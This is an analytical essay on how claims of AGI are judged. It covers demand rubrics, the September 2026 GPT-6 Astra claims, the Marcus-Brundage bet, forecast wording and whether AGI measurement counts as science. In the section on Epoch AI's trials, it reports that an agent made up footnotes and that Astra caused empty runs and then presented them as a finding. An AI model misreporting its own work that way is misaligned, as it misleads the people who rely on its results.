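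### Rating what each question demands

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou et al., 2025) describes tasks by the abilities and knowledge they require, rather than trying to collect every kind of task. It introduces 18 rubrics for rating a question's demands, on scales such as logical reasoning, attention, spatial reasoning and knowledge of natural science. GPT-4o reads each question alongside a rubric and assigns a level from 0 to 5, according to *Scales++* (2025), which uses the ratings to pick smaller and cheaper sets of test questions. A question about a railway timetable might get 2 for quantitative reasoning, 3 for identifying relevant information and 0 for understanding other minds.

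A rating of this kind does not depend on who takes the test. As models improve, a larger share of them answer a given question correctly, but the question still requires the same amount of reasoning. The ratings can also show why a model failed and help predict where it will fail next. The simplified example below uses invented numbers and questions that differ only in the quantitative reasoning they require.

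| | Level 2 questions | Level 4 questions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old benchmark | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Model's correct answers | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| New benchmark | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Predicted correct answers | 9 | 27 | 36 |

Someone who knew only the model's average on the old benchmark would expect it to score about 60 per cent on the new one. Someone who also knew its success rates at each level, 90 and 30 per cent, would expect 36 per cent.

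The full method uses all the scales together and a rating of how hard the answer is to guess. Zhou and colleagues use these ratings to build an "assessor", a separate program that estimates a model's chance of success on each new question. They report that it predicts performance well, both on new questions of familiar kinds and on tasks and benchmarks it had not encountered. They note that traditional benchmark results have been limited in predicting success on individual questions.

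DeepMind's 2023 grid assigns levels to systems but doesn't specify which tasks to test them on. Zhou and colleagues first assign levels to the tasks, using written rubrics that another team could apply, and then infer a system's abilities from its results. Their scales can also be tested. If an assessor that used the task ratings predicted a model's results no better than the model's average score did, there would be little reason to keep the ratings.

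The ratings come from a language model, however, and may reflect its systematic errors. If GPT-4o overrated the reasoning in every long question, the scales would partly measure length, so people should check a sample of the ratings. The predictions will probably also be less accurate for work that depends on something the scales leave out. For example, none of the 16 dimensions that *Scales++* lists covers remembering earlier events in a weeks-long project.

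### What a general factor would mean

Zhou and colleagues' many scales would be unnecessary if a single ability explained nearly all the differences between models. The evidence for this is mixed. Ilić and Gignac found that models that did well on one test tended to do well on others, but Burnell and other colleagues needed three factors to explain the differences.

An example shows how much of a general factor could come from computing power alone. Suppose two tests have a correlation of 0.70 across a group of models, and each has a correlation of 0.80 with the computing power used to train them. The standard formula for a partial correlation estimates how closely the two tests would agree among models with equal computing power:

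(0.70 − 0.80 × 0.80) ÷ (1 − 0.80²) = 0.06 ÷ 0.36 ≈ 0.17

Extra computing power might give models a general ability, or it might improve many separate skills at once. Either way, scores on different tests would rise together, and most of that agreement would disappear if researchers compared only models trained with similar amounts of computing power. It would be more informative to train a model further on one skill and see whether its scores on unrelated tests improved.

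The comparison with people is also misleading because developers choose what a model learns. A company may train its next model on more mathematics, programming and science because customers want all three. The model's scores in these subjects would then rise together for commercial reasons, and studies of human intelligence have no close parallel to this.

A factor analysis also misses any ability that all the models lack, just as it misses one that nearly all people share. A model could therefore have the highest general factor score of any AI system and still be unable to store new memories.

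### Epoch AI's test on its own work

The Epoch Capabilities Index also summarises each model with one main number, which raises the question of how well that number predicts real work. Researchers at Epoch AI have tested models on tasks from their own jobs. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 had matched professionals on GDPval, but the best agents available failed all three tasks that Anson Ho, one of the researchers, took from his work. One agent rebuilt an interactive website for an economic model, but its forecasts differed greatly from the original's. Another wrote an article, but after about forty comments it still had so many small errors that Ho would rather have started again. A third copied an article to a publishing site and made up the footnotes. Ho spent only 30 to 60 minutes on each task, so a more patient user might have got better results.

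In a larger test in October, six models attempted 11 tasks, including graphic design, data analysis and planning research. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background information as a new employee, and one attempt without help. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the top two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the criteria for an employee's work. This does not mean they did 65 per cent of the job, since they may have met the easier criteria, and Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In one experiment, Astra set such a low limit on the length of the tested models' output that 22 per cent of runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models.

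In the results Hong published in November for newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were nearly level on the index, but on the work, which people had graded by hand, Fable averaged 82 per cent and Astra 65. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. The models also rated their own output above better human work. Burnell and colleagues see cognitive tests and trials of real work as complementary. Here, for example, a test of metacognition might help to explain why a model fails to identify its own work as worse.

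The 17-point gap is a good reason not to rely on the index alone when choosing between these two models for research work. It is much weaker evidence that the index is wrong, because models with different strengths can have the same overall value. Lee found, for example, that GPT-6 Astra led in mathematics but trailed in software engineering.

Luck may also explain part of the gap. Suppose the November test had 11 tasks, like October's, and the difference between the two models' scores had a standard deviation of 25 points across tasks. The standard error of the average difference would be 25 ÷ √11, or about 7.5 points. With so few tasks, a 95 per cent interval extends 2.23 standard errors each way, or about 17 points, so Fable's lead would be barely distinguishable from chance. If the standard deviation were 15 points, the interval would extend only about 10 points each way and the lead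 would be clear.

Comparing two models with nearly equal index values also can't show whether the index predicts anything. Similarly, height can't show which of two equally tall basketball players is better, even though being tall helps people become professionals. October's results offer a little evidence that benchmarks predict performance across a wider range of scores. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, struggled even with well-defined tasks, and they also score lower on Epoch's separate cybersecurity index.

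The choice of tasks affects the results too. Before publishing October's results, Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. AI will keep falling short on a test that drops tasks once AI can do them, however much of the job it has taken over. A better test of the index would use the same tasks in every round, including those AI can already do, and would include many models with widely different index values.

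## Judging a claim that AGI has arrived or a forecast has come true

When Greg Brockman and Jensen Huang said in September 2026 that AGI had arrived with GPT-6 Astra, the model already had published scores on several hard tests. Few people disputed the scores. The disagreement was about what they showed, which depends on the same choices of definition, tasks, people and conditions that go into building a test.

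### What the two men said

On 3 September, the day OpenAI released Astra, Brockman told reporters, "For me personally, I do think we're there", according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* (2026). He also thought it "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Axios reported that he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he called the term a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026). He was vaguer still in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, saying the model that crosses "most people's AGI threshold" might be the previous one, Astra or the next one.

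These statements don't all make the same claim. "We're there" could turn out to be false, but the claim that an era has begun is much harder to disprove, especially if any of three models might have started it. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, reads the claim about an era as a historical one, like dating the start of the smartphone era, which people can only do in retrospect.

Huang was blunter, writing on X on 6 September that "AGI has arrived". He congratulated OpenAI and mentioned that Astra had trained on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips. In March he had offered a measure of AGI, the ability to create a $1 billion company, but Roytburg (2026) notes in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* that he left it out of the September post. Between the two statements, TechSpot reports, he told investors that the milestone was senseless and that AGI had already arrived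 for certain tasks.

Nvidia also invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). The investment is a good reason to ask Huang for evidence, but it doesn't show that he is wrong.

The same article says Brockman used the definition in OpenAI's charter, which it describes as systems generally smarter than humans. But the charter defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work, and the article quotes nothing from Brockman that adopts either version. The AGI Society therefore seems right that neither man specified a definition. "Generally smarter than humans" would not have settled much anyway. In comments to Information Age, Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asked which humans, smarter at what, and using what tools.

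### Astra against the tests that researchers had proposed

Since neither man named a test, the AGI Society collected tests that others had proposed and looked for Astra's results on them. It found no generally accepted test for AGI, and some of the evidence it found concerned Astra more directly than the rest.

Apart from the ARC-AGI-3 games, OpenAI reported that Astra itself scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench. The tests differ in difficulty, so these scores can't be averaged to measure how general Astra is.

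For the Turing test and the Lovelace Test, the comparison relies on evidence from earlier GPT models. The Lovelace Test requires a system to produce something that its designers cannot explain by how they built it. Astra probably converses at least as well as its predecessors, but that may not be true of every ability, since a new model can be worse than an old one at particular things.

Within days of the two statements, OpenAI announced that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. An internal model stronger than Astra found the proof, and Astra then helped to formalise and verify it. The proof is strong evidence of what OpenAI's systems can do together, but it doesn't show that Astra could have found the proof alone.

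Astra had no direct results for some of the proposed abilities. The society's list includes several tests that a language model could not attempt without a robot, such as one named after Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine has to make coffee in an unfamiliar house. Whether the missing results count against Astra depends on the definition of AGI. DeepMind's 2023 grid leaves out physical tasks, while the OECD's scales include them.

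ARC Prize, whose games supplied the most quoted evidence for the claim, didn't accept it either, because the games are much simpler than the real world. It had said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI, so it was not changing its standard in response to Astra's score. It is now also considering how to test whether AI systems can improve themselves.

### Marcus and the ten tasks

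On the day of the launch, Gary Marcus's *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) said that the model was by most reports a genuine advance. Marcus was pleased that it built symbolic models of the games, an approach he had long recommended. He thought the key unknown was how robust this ability was, and expected Astra to do best where a computer can check the answer. He was harsher about Huang, who he said had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat" (quoted in Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*).

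In December 2024, Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, made a bet about ten tasks. They agreed in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* that success on eight of them would be strong evidence that AI had become general.

| Standard | Tasks |
|---|---|
| An ordinary adult | Follow a new film, including when to laugh; answer questions about a new novel; write an accurate short biography or obituary; learn almost any new video game within hours |
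| An expert | Write a persuasive legal brief with no invented cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert |
| The best people in the world | Write a Pulitzer-calibre book; write an Oscar-calibre screenplay; make a Nobel-calibre discovery; turn mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can verify |

On launch day, Marcus said that as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded on any of them, according to a copy of his remarks that gleem posted in *On Progress Toward AGI*. A few days later, an anonymous blog post, *Jensen Huang Claims AGI Has Arrived*, reported that Marcus credited Astra with one or two. Neither count came from the judges the bet provides for.

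Forrester objects that several of the tasks describe superintelligence, and the arithmetic supports this. A system that completed every task in the first two rows of the table would have only six successes. To reach eight, it would also have to complete two tasks from the last row, which most winners of ordinary writing prizes and most research scientists could not do.

But Marcus and Brundage only said that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality, not that a system with fewer must lack it. Roytburg's article obscures this distinction by presenting the list as a way to make the "well-educated adult" definition of AGI tangible, as if well-educated adults could generally write Oscar-calibre screenplays. The first four tasks are the most useful for refuting Brockman's claim. If Astra reliably failed to follow a film that most adults can follow, that would count against the claim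 under any definition based on matching people, whereas a mediocre screenplay would show very little.

The bet is also about AI in general rather than one model. The ten successes cannot come from ten completely separate systems, but the judges may allow some tailoring. The Navier–Stokes proof could therefore help Brundage win if the judges considered it equal to a Nobel-calibre discovery made with little human help, even though it is poor evidence about Astra.

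### The case that AGI is already here

Some people had argued for the conclusion before Astra existed. In February 2026, *Nature* published "Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear", an essay by Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks. It relied heavily on what existing models could do, including their success at the Turing test.

Critics sometimes underrate this way of arguing. We also judge other people's intelligence from what they say and do, because we have no direct access to their reasoning, and we don't expect an intelligent person to be good at everything. Each benchmark is narrow, but a model that does well on hundreds of unrelated ones is hard to dismiss as a specialist.

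Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, reply that the essay redefines AGI. They say that the term originally meant flexible competence in unfamiliar conditions, and that companies can train models to do well on benchmarks. The program Eugene Goostman reportedly passed a version of the Turing test by exploiting superficial cues and gullible judges.

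Their deeper objection is that the same behaviour can come from different processes. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs that contained people, including photographs they had never seen. Nobody concludes that the pigeons could reason about people. In a more recent study, language models and people often agreed when rating the reliability of news sources, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people held back from judging while the models stayed confident.

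The news study is the better argument because it found a difference in behaviour. A tester could give models more cases with weak evidence and count how often they admit doubt. The pigeons' limitations would also show up as soon as someone tested them on another task. If a system used an alien process but never failed where people succeed, it would be hard to say what it lacked, at least for anyone who judges systems, as Morris and colleagues do, by what they can do.

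Some of the critics' evidence soon became outdated. They wrote that AI's mathematical successes mostly recombined known techniques on problems that were sometimes just obscure. That is hard to say of Navier–Stokes. They also doubted that models could cope with novelty, but Astra has since outpaced most people at learning games it had never seen. Their economic evidence, such as a forecast that AI would raise productivity by at most 0.66 per cent over ten years, was always indirect, because companies can be slow to adopt a capable technology.

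Forrester, a consultancy, argues that Astra specifically has reached "competent" AGI, the first of Forrester's four stages. Its argument has the merit of using criteria that it wrote down in August 2025, which define AGI as software that pursues goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating, and building tools. Forrester judges that Astra clearly builds tools, since it wrote its own code to solve some of the games, but that it learns new skills only within a session and collaborates unreliably.

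That stage requires too little. A competent AGI need only work "within a specific domain under close supervision", which hardly fits a definition that began with pursuing goals across domains. Forrester also says at one point that Astra is barely over the threshold on two of the three criteria, without explaining why two are enough. Writing criteria a year in advance stops people from adjusting them to suit the result, but it doesn't make them any harder to meet.

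### Where the verdict changes

The table applies several published standards to Astra as it stood in September 2026.

| What AGI has to do | Evidence about Astra | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt an open-ended range of tasks | The first large language models already did | AGI, but so were models years earlier |
| Learn, collaborate and build tools under supervision | Has done all of these, some of them unreliably | AGI, barely |
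| Learn every skill people can, as efficiently | Very strong on one family of games | Not shown |
| Outperform people at most economically valuable work | Good computer-use scores, but no GDPval score at launch | Not shown |
| Create a $1 billion company | None yet | Not shown |
| Keep learning by itself after training | What it learned in a game did not last beyond the run | Not AGI |

A verdict of "not shown" is about the evidence, so it might change even if the model doesn't. For the charter's definition, the obvious missing evidence is a score on GDPval, OpenAI's own test of professional work. Both TechRepublic and EconoTimes (2026) noted that the launch material didn't include one. A high score would have considerably strengthened Brockman's case, even though GDPval covers only some kinds of work.

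Even on a single test, whether a system outperforms people can depend on which people it is compared with. Astra scored 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard harness, which is below the typical successful player's 100 per cent but above the 48 per cent that OpenAI estimated for the average tester on the public games.

In OpenAI's preferred harness, Astra does well on either comparison, which raises the question of whether the harness should count. Bauschard points out that people rely on notebooks, calculators and other people, so testing an AI without its tools may be unfair. This is reasonable, but the claim is then about the model together with its tools. TechRepublic reports that Nvidia got 100 per cent on the same test by giving Claude Opus 5, which scored about 30 per cent alone, elaborate memory and tools. Anyone who treats Astra's near-perfect score as the arrival of AGI should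 explain why Nvidia's system doesn't qualify as well.

The required reliability matters at least as much. *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu about why people still won't call GPT-6 AGI, reports that Astra can work alone for 12 hours if success half the time is enough. This falls to 70 minutes if the user wants success four times out of five. An employer who had to redo half of a worker's 12-hour projects would probably not call the worker competent at them.

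Huxiu also argues that the disagreement shows AGI hasn't arrived, because a real arrival would end it. That doesn't follow, since people who define AGI differently, such as Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Joscha Bach, can keep disagreeing whatever a machine can do.

The economist Basil Halperin proposes a test based on interest rates rather than benchmarks. He told Roytburg that if investors expected AGI to speed up economic growth, real interest rates (rates after inflation) should rise by roughly one percentage point for each extra point of growth. Growth of 10 per cent a year would then mean real rates of around 10 per cent. Rates have risen by three to four points since 2021, partly because of spending on data centres, but Astra's release hardly moved them. He also cited a study by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, which found that long-term Treasury yields fell slightly, on average, around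 major model releases.

Interest rates are hard for an AI company to game, but they reflect what investors expect AI to do to the economy. Investors may be wrong, or may expect laws and habits to delay the effects of a system that is already capable. Interest rates are a reasonable check on predictions of explosive growth, but they can't show whether Astra matches people at most mental tasks.

Taken literally, Huang's statement is true under a few weak definitions, unsupported under most of the demanding ones, and false under at least one. Brockman's personal opinion is compatible with all of this because he left the definition to his listeners. The public evidence supports at most a narrower claim, that in September 2026 Astra could learn an unfamiliar, rule-governed game at least as efficiently as a typical successful human player, provided it could keep its earlier reasoning.

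### How wording moves a forecast

People who predict AGI also have to choose a definition, and a small change in wording can move the date by decades. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. They asked some when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance by 2047. They asked others the same question about every occupation, and the combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance by 2116.

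The 69-year gap makes little logical sense. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every occupation too. Both questions were about feasibility, so slow adoption should not explain the gap. Perhaps "every occupation" made people think of surgeons and teachers, while "every task" suggested something more like a benchmark. The forecasts were also unstable, as a similar survey a year earlier had produced dates of 2060 and 2164. These numbers are too old to be a guide to what researchers expect now, but they show why it matters to check a question's wording before quoting the forecast.

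A forecast also needs a resolution rule, which states what would count as the forecast coming true. One forecast discussed on the blog Astral Codex Ten gave a 25 per cent chance of AGI by 2027, defined as AI intelligent enough to do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs. A sceptical commenter tried to turn this into a bet on whether employment in those fields would fall by 5 per cent by the end of 2027. Employment is much easier to check than intelligence, but it depends on more than what AI can do. The forecaster could be right about AI and still lose the bet because employers were slow to use it, or be wrong and win because of a recession.

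Metaculus, a website where people forecast public questions, has long run two AGI questions that avoid this problem by naming tests. Its question about "weakly general" AI requires a single system to do four things:

- pass a Turing test of the kind used for the silver Loebner Prize, a contest that has since lapsed
- score at least 90 per cent on a hard version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a reader can tell what a pronoun refers to
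- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam
- explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play

The question about full general AI requires a system to pass a longer Turing test, score highly on sets of exam and programming problems, and use a robot to assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari from its instructions.

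These rules are far easier to check than "AGI has arrived", but they can give odd results. A system could be better than people at every kind of office work and still leave the second question open because it couldn't fit a small plastic wheel. The first could stay open because nobody had run a modern model on an old Atari game under the right conditions. A Metaculus date for AGI is a forecast of when the last item on one of these lists will be met.

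Marcus and Brundage tried to deal with the second problem by letting judges count a task as feasible even if no system has attempted it, provided that success would take only modest resources. They suggest about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. This prevents a task from failing merely because it has no commercial value. But the judges must then estimate what a system would have done, and two honest panels might disagree.

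They have also had to clarify the wording, specifying that the obituaries should match those in the *New York Times* in length and quality. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns, they narrowed the task about proofs, which now requires success on all 20 papers from different areas of mathematics and limits how much background the papers can assume. Astra's help in formalising one proof is therefore relevant to this task but far from enough to complete it.

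The bet is still open, and Brundage has until the end of 2027. He gives $20,000 to charity if fewer than eight tasks are feasible, and Marcus gives $2,000 if Brundage is right. In early 2025, forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83 per cent chance. That was long before Astra, so it is weak evidence of his chances now.

### The clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft

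For several years, a declaration of AGI could have had large financial consequences, because Microsoft's licence excluded AGI and OpenAI's board decided what counted as AGI. OpenAI therefore had a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft had a reason to resist, and the definition in OpenAI's charter was open to dispute. In December 2024, The Information reported that the two companies had privately agreed to define AGI as systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profit. Profit can be measured, but it is a poor measure of intelligence, because a very useful narrow product might reach the threshold while a general system that OpenAI gave away might not.

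In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft announced a new arrangement under which an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft would keep receiving a share of OpenAI's revenue until the panel verified AGI. Its rights to confidential research methods would last until that verification or 2030, whichever came first. Its rights to models and products would run until 2032 and include models developed after AGI.

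This was an improvement, because the company making the claim would no longer be the only judge of it. It also reduced how much depended on the verdict. But the announcement didn't name the experts or say what test they would apply, so the panel would have had to begin by choosing a definition, and both companies would have known which choice would cost them money.

Under the October 2025 terms, the panel would have had to verify a formal declaration of AGI, but it never ruled on Astra. Huxiu reports that a later agreement replaced the AGI trigger with a fixed term. No one therefore had to verify Brockman's claim when he welcomed reporters to the AGI era in September 2026. When reporters asked that month whether he was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term "AGI" was no longer tied to a contractual trigger, according to Siegler.

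## Deciding whether the work counts as science

In June 2025, WIRED reported that OpenAI had drafted a paper called "Five Levels of General AI Capabilities" but had not published it. The version WIRED had seen, from September 2024, described a range of capabilities rather than giving a single definition of AGI, arguing that the term was vague and turned a gradual change into a yes-or-no question. An AI at level 1 could use language fluently and do many tasks at least as well as a beginner, and one at level 2 could do work that might take a trained expert an hour. The draft also predicted how progress might affect jobs, education, science and politics.

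WIRED's sources gave different reasons for the delay. Some said the paper could have made it harder for OpenAI to declare AGI, which gave the company leverage over Microsoft under a clause in their contract. Willison (2026) reports in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that the clause appeared to end in April 2026. Another of WIRED's sources said the draft fell short of OpenAI's technical standards. OpenAI denied that it was protecting the partnership and said it was concentrating on empirical methods for evaluating progress toward AGI that other researchers could reproduce and use. It described the five levels as an early attempt at classification and terminology, not a scientific research paper.

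OpenAI's distinction is worth taking seriously even if the company may have had a commercial reason to play the paper down. For example, the draft's level 2, "work that takes an expert an hour", could become a test fairly easily, because METR already times skilled people on tasks. But nobody can find out whether a model has reached that level until somebody chooses the tasks and runs them.

### OpenAI's later work against its own standard

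Three months after WIRED's report, OpenAI published GDPval, its test of professional work. OpenAI promised "evidence rather than guesswork" in *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), and GDPval largely meets the standard the company had set. Anyone can use the test's public tasks and automatic grader. The result also went against OpenAI's interests, because a model from its rival Anthropic came first.

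Repeating the original study exactly would be difficult. Patwardhan and colleagues collected Claude's answers through Anthropic's own app to include a new feature for creating files, and the app can change at any time. GPT-5 won 5 percentage points more often when they told it to check its work and gave it extra software, so another team would need the same instructions and software, as well as many expert graders.

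A second publication fits the standard less well. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". It defined this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

Much of the evidence concerns how much OpenAI's researchers use AI agents. By mid-August, the agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day of human work, and the median researcher used more than $600 of computation a day. These figures show that researchers found the agents worth running, but not that the agents did an intern's job. Researchers also ran more experiments than ever, though OpenAI notes that its computing power had grown too.

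Success rates are more relevant to the claim. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had completed the tasks researchers gave them, and measured success rates generally rose between January and July. But over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. The definition of an intern allows for human direction but doesn't specify how much, so it's unclear whether this counts against the claim. OpenAI also left out tasks whose outcome the classifier couldn't determine, and if those were mostly failures, the true success rate was lower than the reported one.

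OpenAI calls these measurements preliminary and explains some of its methods, which is more than most companies do. But the data come from its own staff's private sessions, so outsiders cannot repeat the analysis. If reproducibility separates science from early classification, the claim about the intern counts as early classification.

The same publication also depends on a classification, because counting the words agents produce would not show what researchers use agents for. OpenAI used a scheme from Epoch AI to sort the agents' output into six phases of research: deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating.

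### Whether classifying things can be science

The view that only repeatable results count is attractive in practice because it gives people a way to settle disputes. OpenAI could back its objection to ARC Prize's harness by running the public games again, but it had no such test to support Sam Altman's placement of o1 at level 2. Numbered levels can also make a guess look like a measurement, since "level 2" sounds more exact than "fairly good at reasoning". Burnell and colleagues seem to partly share this view, as they hope to move the discussion of AGI away from "subjective claims and speculation".

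But repeatability alone is easy to achieve. Anyone can count the commas in a model's saved answers and get the same total every time.

Some classifications have also been good science. Dmitri Mendeleev built his periodic table from known elements but left gaps in it, and in 1871 he predicted the properties of several missing elements. When Paul-Émile Lecoq de Boisbaudran discovered gallium four years later, his first figure for its density was well below Mendeleev's prediction. He purified his sample, measured it again and got a figure close to the predicted one. Chemists could have proved the table wrong by finding elements that didn't fit the gaps. OpenAI's levels, at least as publicly worded, are much harder to prove wrong in this way.

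People who defend conceptual work argue that it has to be part of the science, because anyone who writes a test has already decided what to test, even if they never write the decision down. *AGI Defined*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, jokes that in the early 1900s, when 70 per cent of work was in agriculture, the internal combustion engine would have met the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter. A careful benchmark of ploughing would have confirmed that result without revealing the flaw in the definition.

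The field's institutions partly accept this argument. Morris and colleagues presented their levels in a position paper at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the main conferences in AI research. Position papers argue for a view instead of reporting findings, so acceptance shows that reviewers thought the paper's argument deserved the field's attention, but not whether the levels work.

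The risk is that the conceptual stage never ends. Morris and colleagues called for a benchmark to go with their levels in November 2023. When Google DeepMind published its next framework in March 2026, it still had no finished set of tasks. The delay may just mean the tasks are hard to write, but evidence can't correct a definition during the years it goes without a test.

### How people learned to measure temperature

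The history of the thermometer, which the philosopher of science Hasok Chang tells in *Inventing Temperature* (2004), is a useful check on both views. It begins with people who had little idea what temperature was.

In the early 1600s, people judged temperature by their sense of hot and cold, and then also with thermoscopes, glass tubes in which a column of liquid moved as the surroundings got warmer or cooler. A thermoscope had no numbers, so it gave only an ordinal scale. People had relied on their senses to judge whether thermoscopes worked, but they could still use thermoscopes to correct those senses. For example, a deep cellar feels warm in winter and cool in summer, but a thermoscope shows that its temperature hardly changes.

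To put a numbered scale on a thermometer, instrument makers needed events that always happen at the same temperature. The reading in boiling water varied with the air pressure, the vessel and whether "boiling" meant the first bubbles or a full boil. In 1777 a Royal Society committee led by Henry Cavendish recommended putting the thermometer in the steam, because its temperature was steadier than the water's.

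A mercury thermometer and an alcohol thermometer could agree at freezing and at boiling but disagree in between. Finding out which liquid expanded evenly would have required a thermometer already known to be right. Jean-André De Luc tried to get around this by mixing equal amounts of hot and cold water and assuming that the mixture's temperature would be halfway between the two. Mercury came closest to the expected reading. But the method assumed that warming water by one degree takes the same amount of heat at any temperature, which nobody had shown.

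In the 1840s Victor Regnault dropped assumptions of this sort and required only that thermometers of the same type agree with one another. Mercury thermometers failed this test at high temperatures because their readings varied with the type of glass. Air thermometers agreed even when he filled them with air at different densities.

Around the same time, William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, used the theory of heat engines to define temperature without relying on any particular substance. He and James Joule then used experiments on gases to estimate how far an air thermometer departed from the new definition, and found that the difference was small.

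Regnault's success supports the demand for repeatable results, since he made progress by refusing to argue about what temperature really was. But agreement between air thermometers couldn't show that a degree near 300 meant the same as a degree near 30. Showing that required Thomson's concept. Thomson's definition, however, came more than two centuries after the first thermoscopes and depended on measurements made with thermometers. If scholars in 1650 had insisted on a final definition before building anything, they would almost certainly have chosen a bad one. Chang describes a process called epistemic iteration, in which people start with a rough concept, build an instrument from it, and use each to correct the other.

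By that standard, a rough definition of AGI is a reasonable place to start, provided that test results can change it. Burnell and colleagues likewise write that the science of AGI "will be iterative in nature" and that their list of faculties will have to change. They mention that some systems already have abilities people lack, such as perceiving their surroundings with laser measurements. But DeepMind changed its concept from levels in 2023 to faculties in 2026 without any measurement of its own in between. ARC Prize, by contrast, has replaced its test twice in response to results, while Chollet's definition of intelligence has stayed much the same since 2019.

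The comparison with temperature is limited because AI companies train their models to do well on tests, whereas measuring water's temperature doesn't change how it boils. OpenAI reports, for instance, that it trained an experimental version of GPT-5 to see whether its performance on GDPval would improve, and it did. Regnault also had some reason to hope that his instruments all responded to one quantity, but it's much less clear that tests of AGI all measure the same thing.

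### The case for giving up on the term

In a 2025 ICML position paper, *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that shared talk of AGI creates an illusion of consensus among people who want different things. They also think it encourages bad science, because researchers can't properly test a claim about something so vague. Choosing what counts as general intelligence means choosing which abilities matter, and more data won't settle that choice because it is partly a question of values. They would rather have researchers pursue several specific goals and let a wider range of people help choose them.

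Journalists have made related complaints. Goldman, in Fortune (2024), thought the lack of an accepted definition of intelligence undermined any attempt to rate AI as more intelligent than people. Scientific American published its complaint under the title *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* objects that a scientific milestone had become a bargaining chip.

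Researchers sometimes have a good reason to change a definition. Those who stopped trusting the Turing test after weak programs fooled some judges had learned something about the test, much as Cavendish's committee had learned something about boiling water. A new definition is more suspicious when it appears after the result and comes from somebody who benefits from it.

Disagreement about values doesn't rule out measurement. Political scientists have argued for decades about what democracy is, and they still rate countries on it. Wallach and colleagues borrowed their four levels of measurement from Robert Adcock and David Collier, who used democracy as their main example. A researcher can define democracy as competitive elections with universal suffrage, and other people can then check the ratings without accepting the definition.

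But this reply still supports much of what Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want. ARC Prize says its games test how efficiently a system learns something unfamiliar, and that description fits the results better than "AGI" does. The term may still be useful for naming the overall goal, but a scientific paper could leave it out of its results without losing anything.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell offers some support to people who want to keep measuring progress toward AGI. In a 2024 essay in *Science*, "Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence", she doubted that intelligence is a single quantity that a machine can simply have more of. But she concluded that long-term scientific investigation, not arguments in the media or the courts, would settle the meaning of AGI, which is contested for now.

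### Six criteria

Readers of a new paper on AGI have to decide how much weight to give it. Six questions cover most of what matters. Does the paper define the construct it claims to measure? Does it specify the tasks? Did anyone collect data? Did people take the same test, and does the paper describe who they were? Can outsiders repeat the work? Could a result have proved the paper's claims wrong?

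Rerunning the same questions is useful, but writing new ones for the same construct is a stricter check. Both are difficult for outsiders if all of a benchmark's questions are secret.

*AwarenessBench* (2026) tested language models on 13 cognitive functions and compared them with three groups of people. The best model beat all three groups on nine functions, but models lagged behind people in metacognition and self-awareness. The study shows that an outside team can collect the kind of data DeepMind's framework still lacks, although it covers only part of the same ground and isn't a replication, because its list of functions is different. Scores had an average range of 45 points among models and 9 among the human groups, but this difference is probably less striking than it sounds, since a group's average hides the differences between its members.

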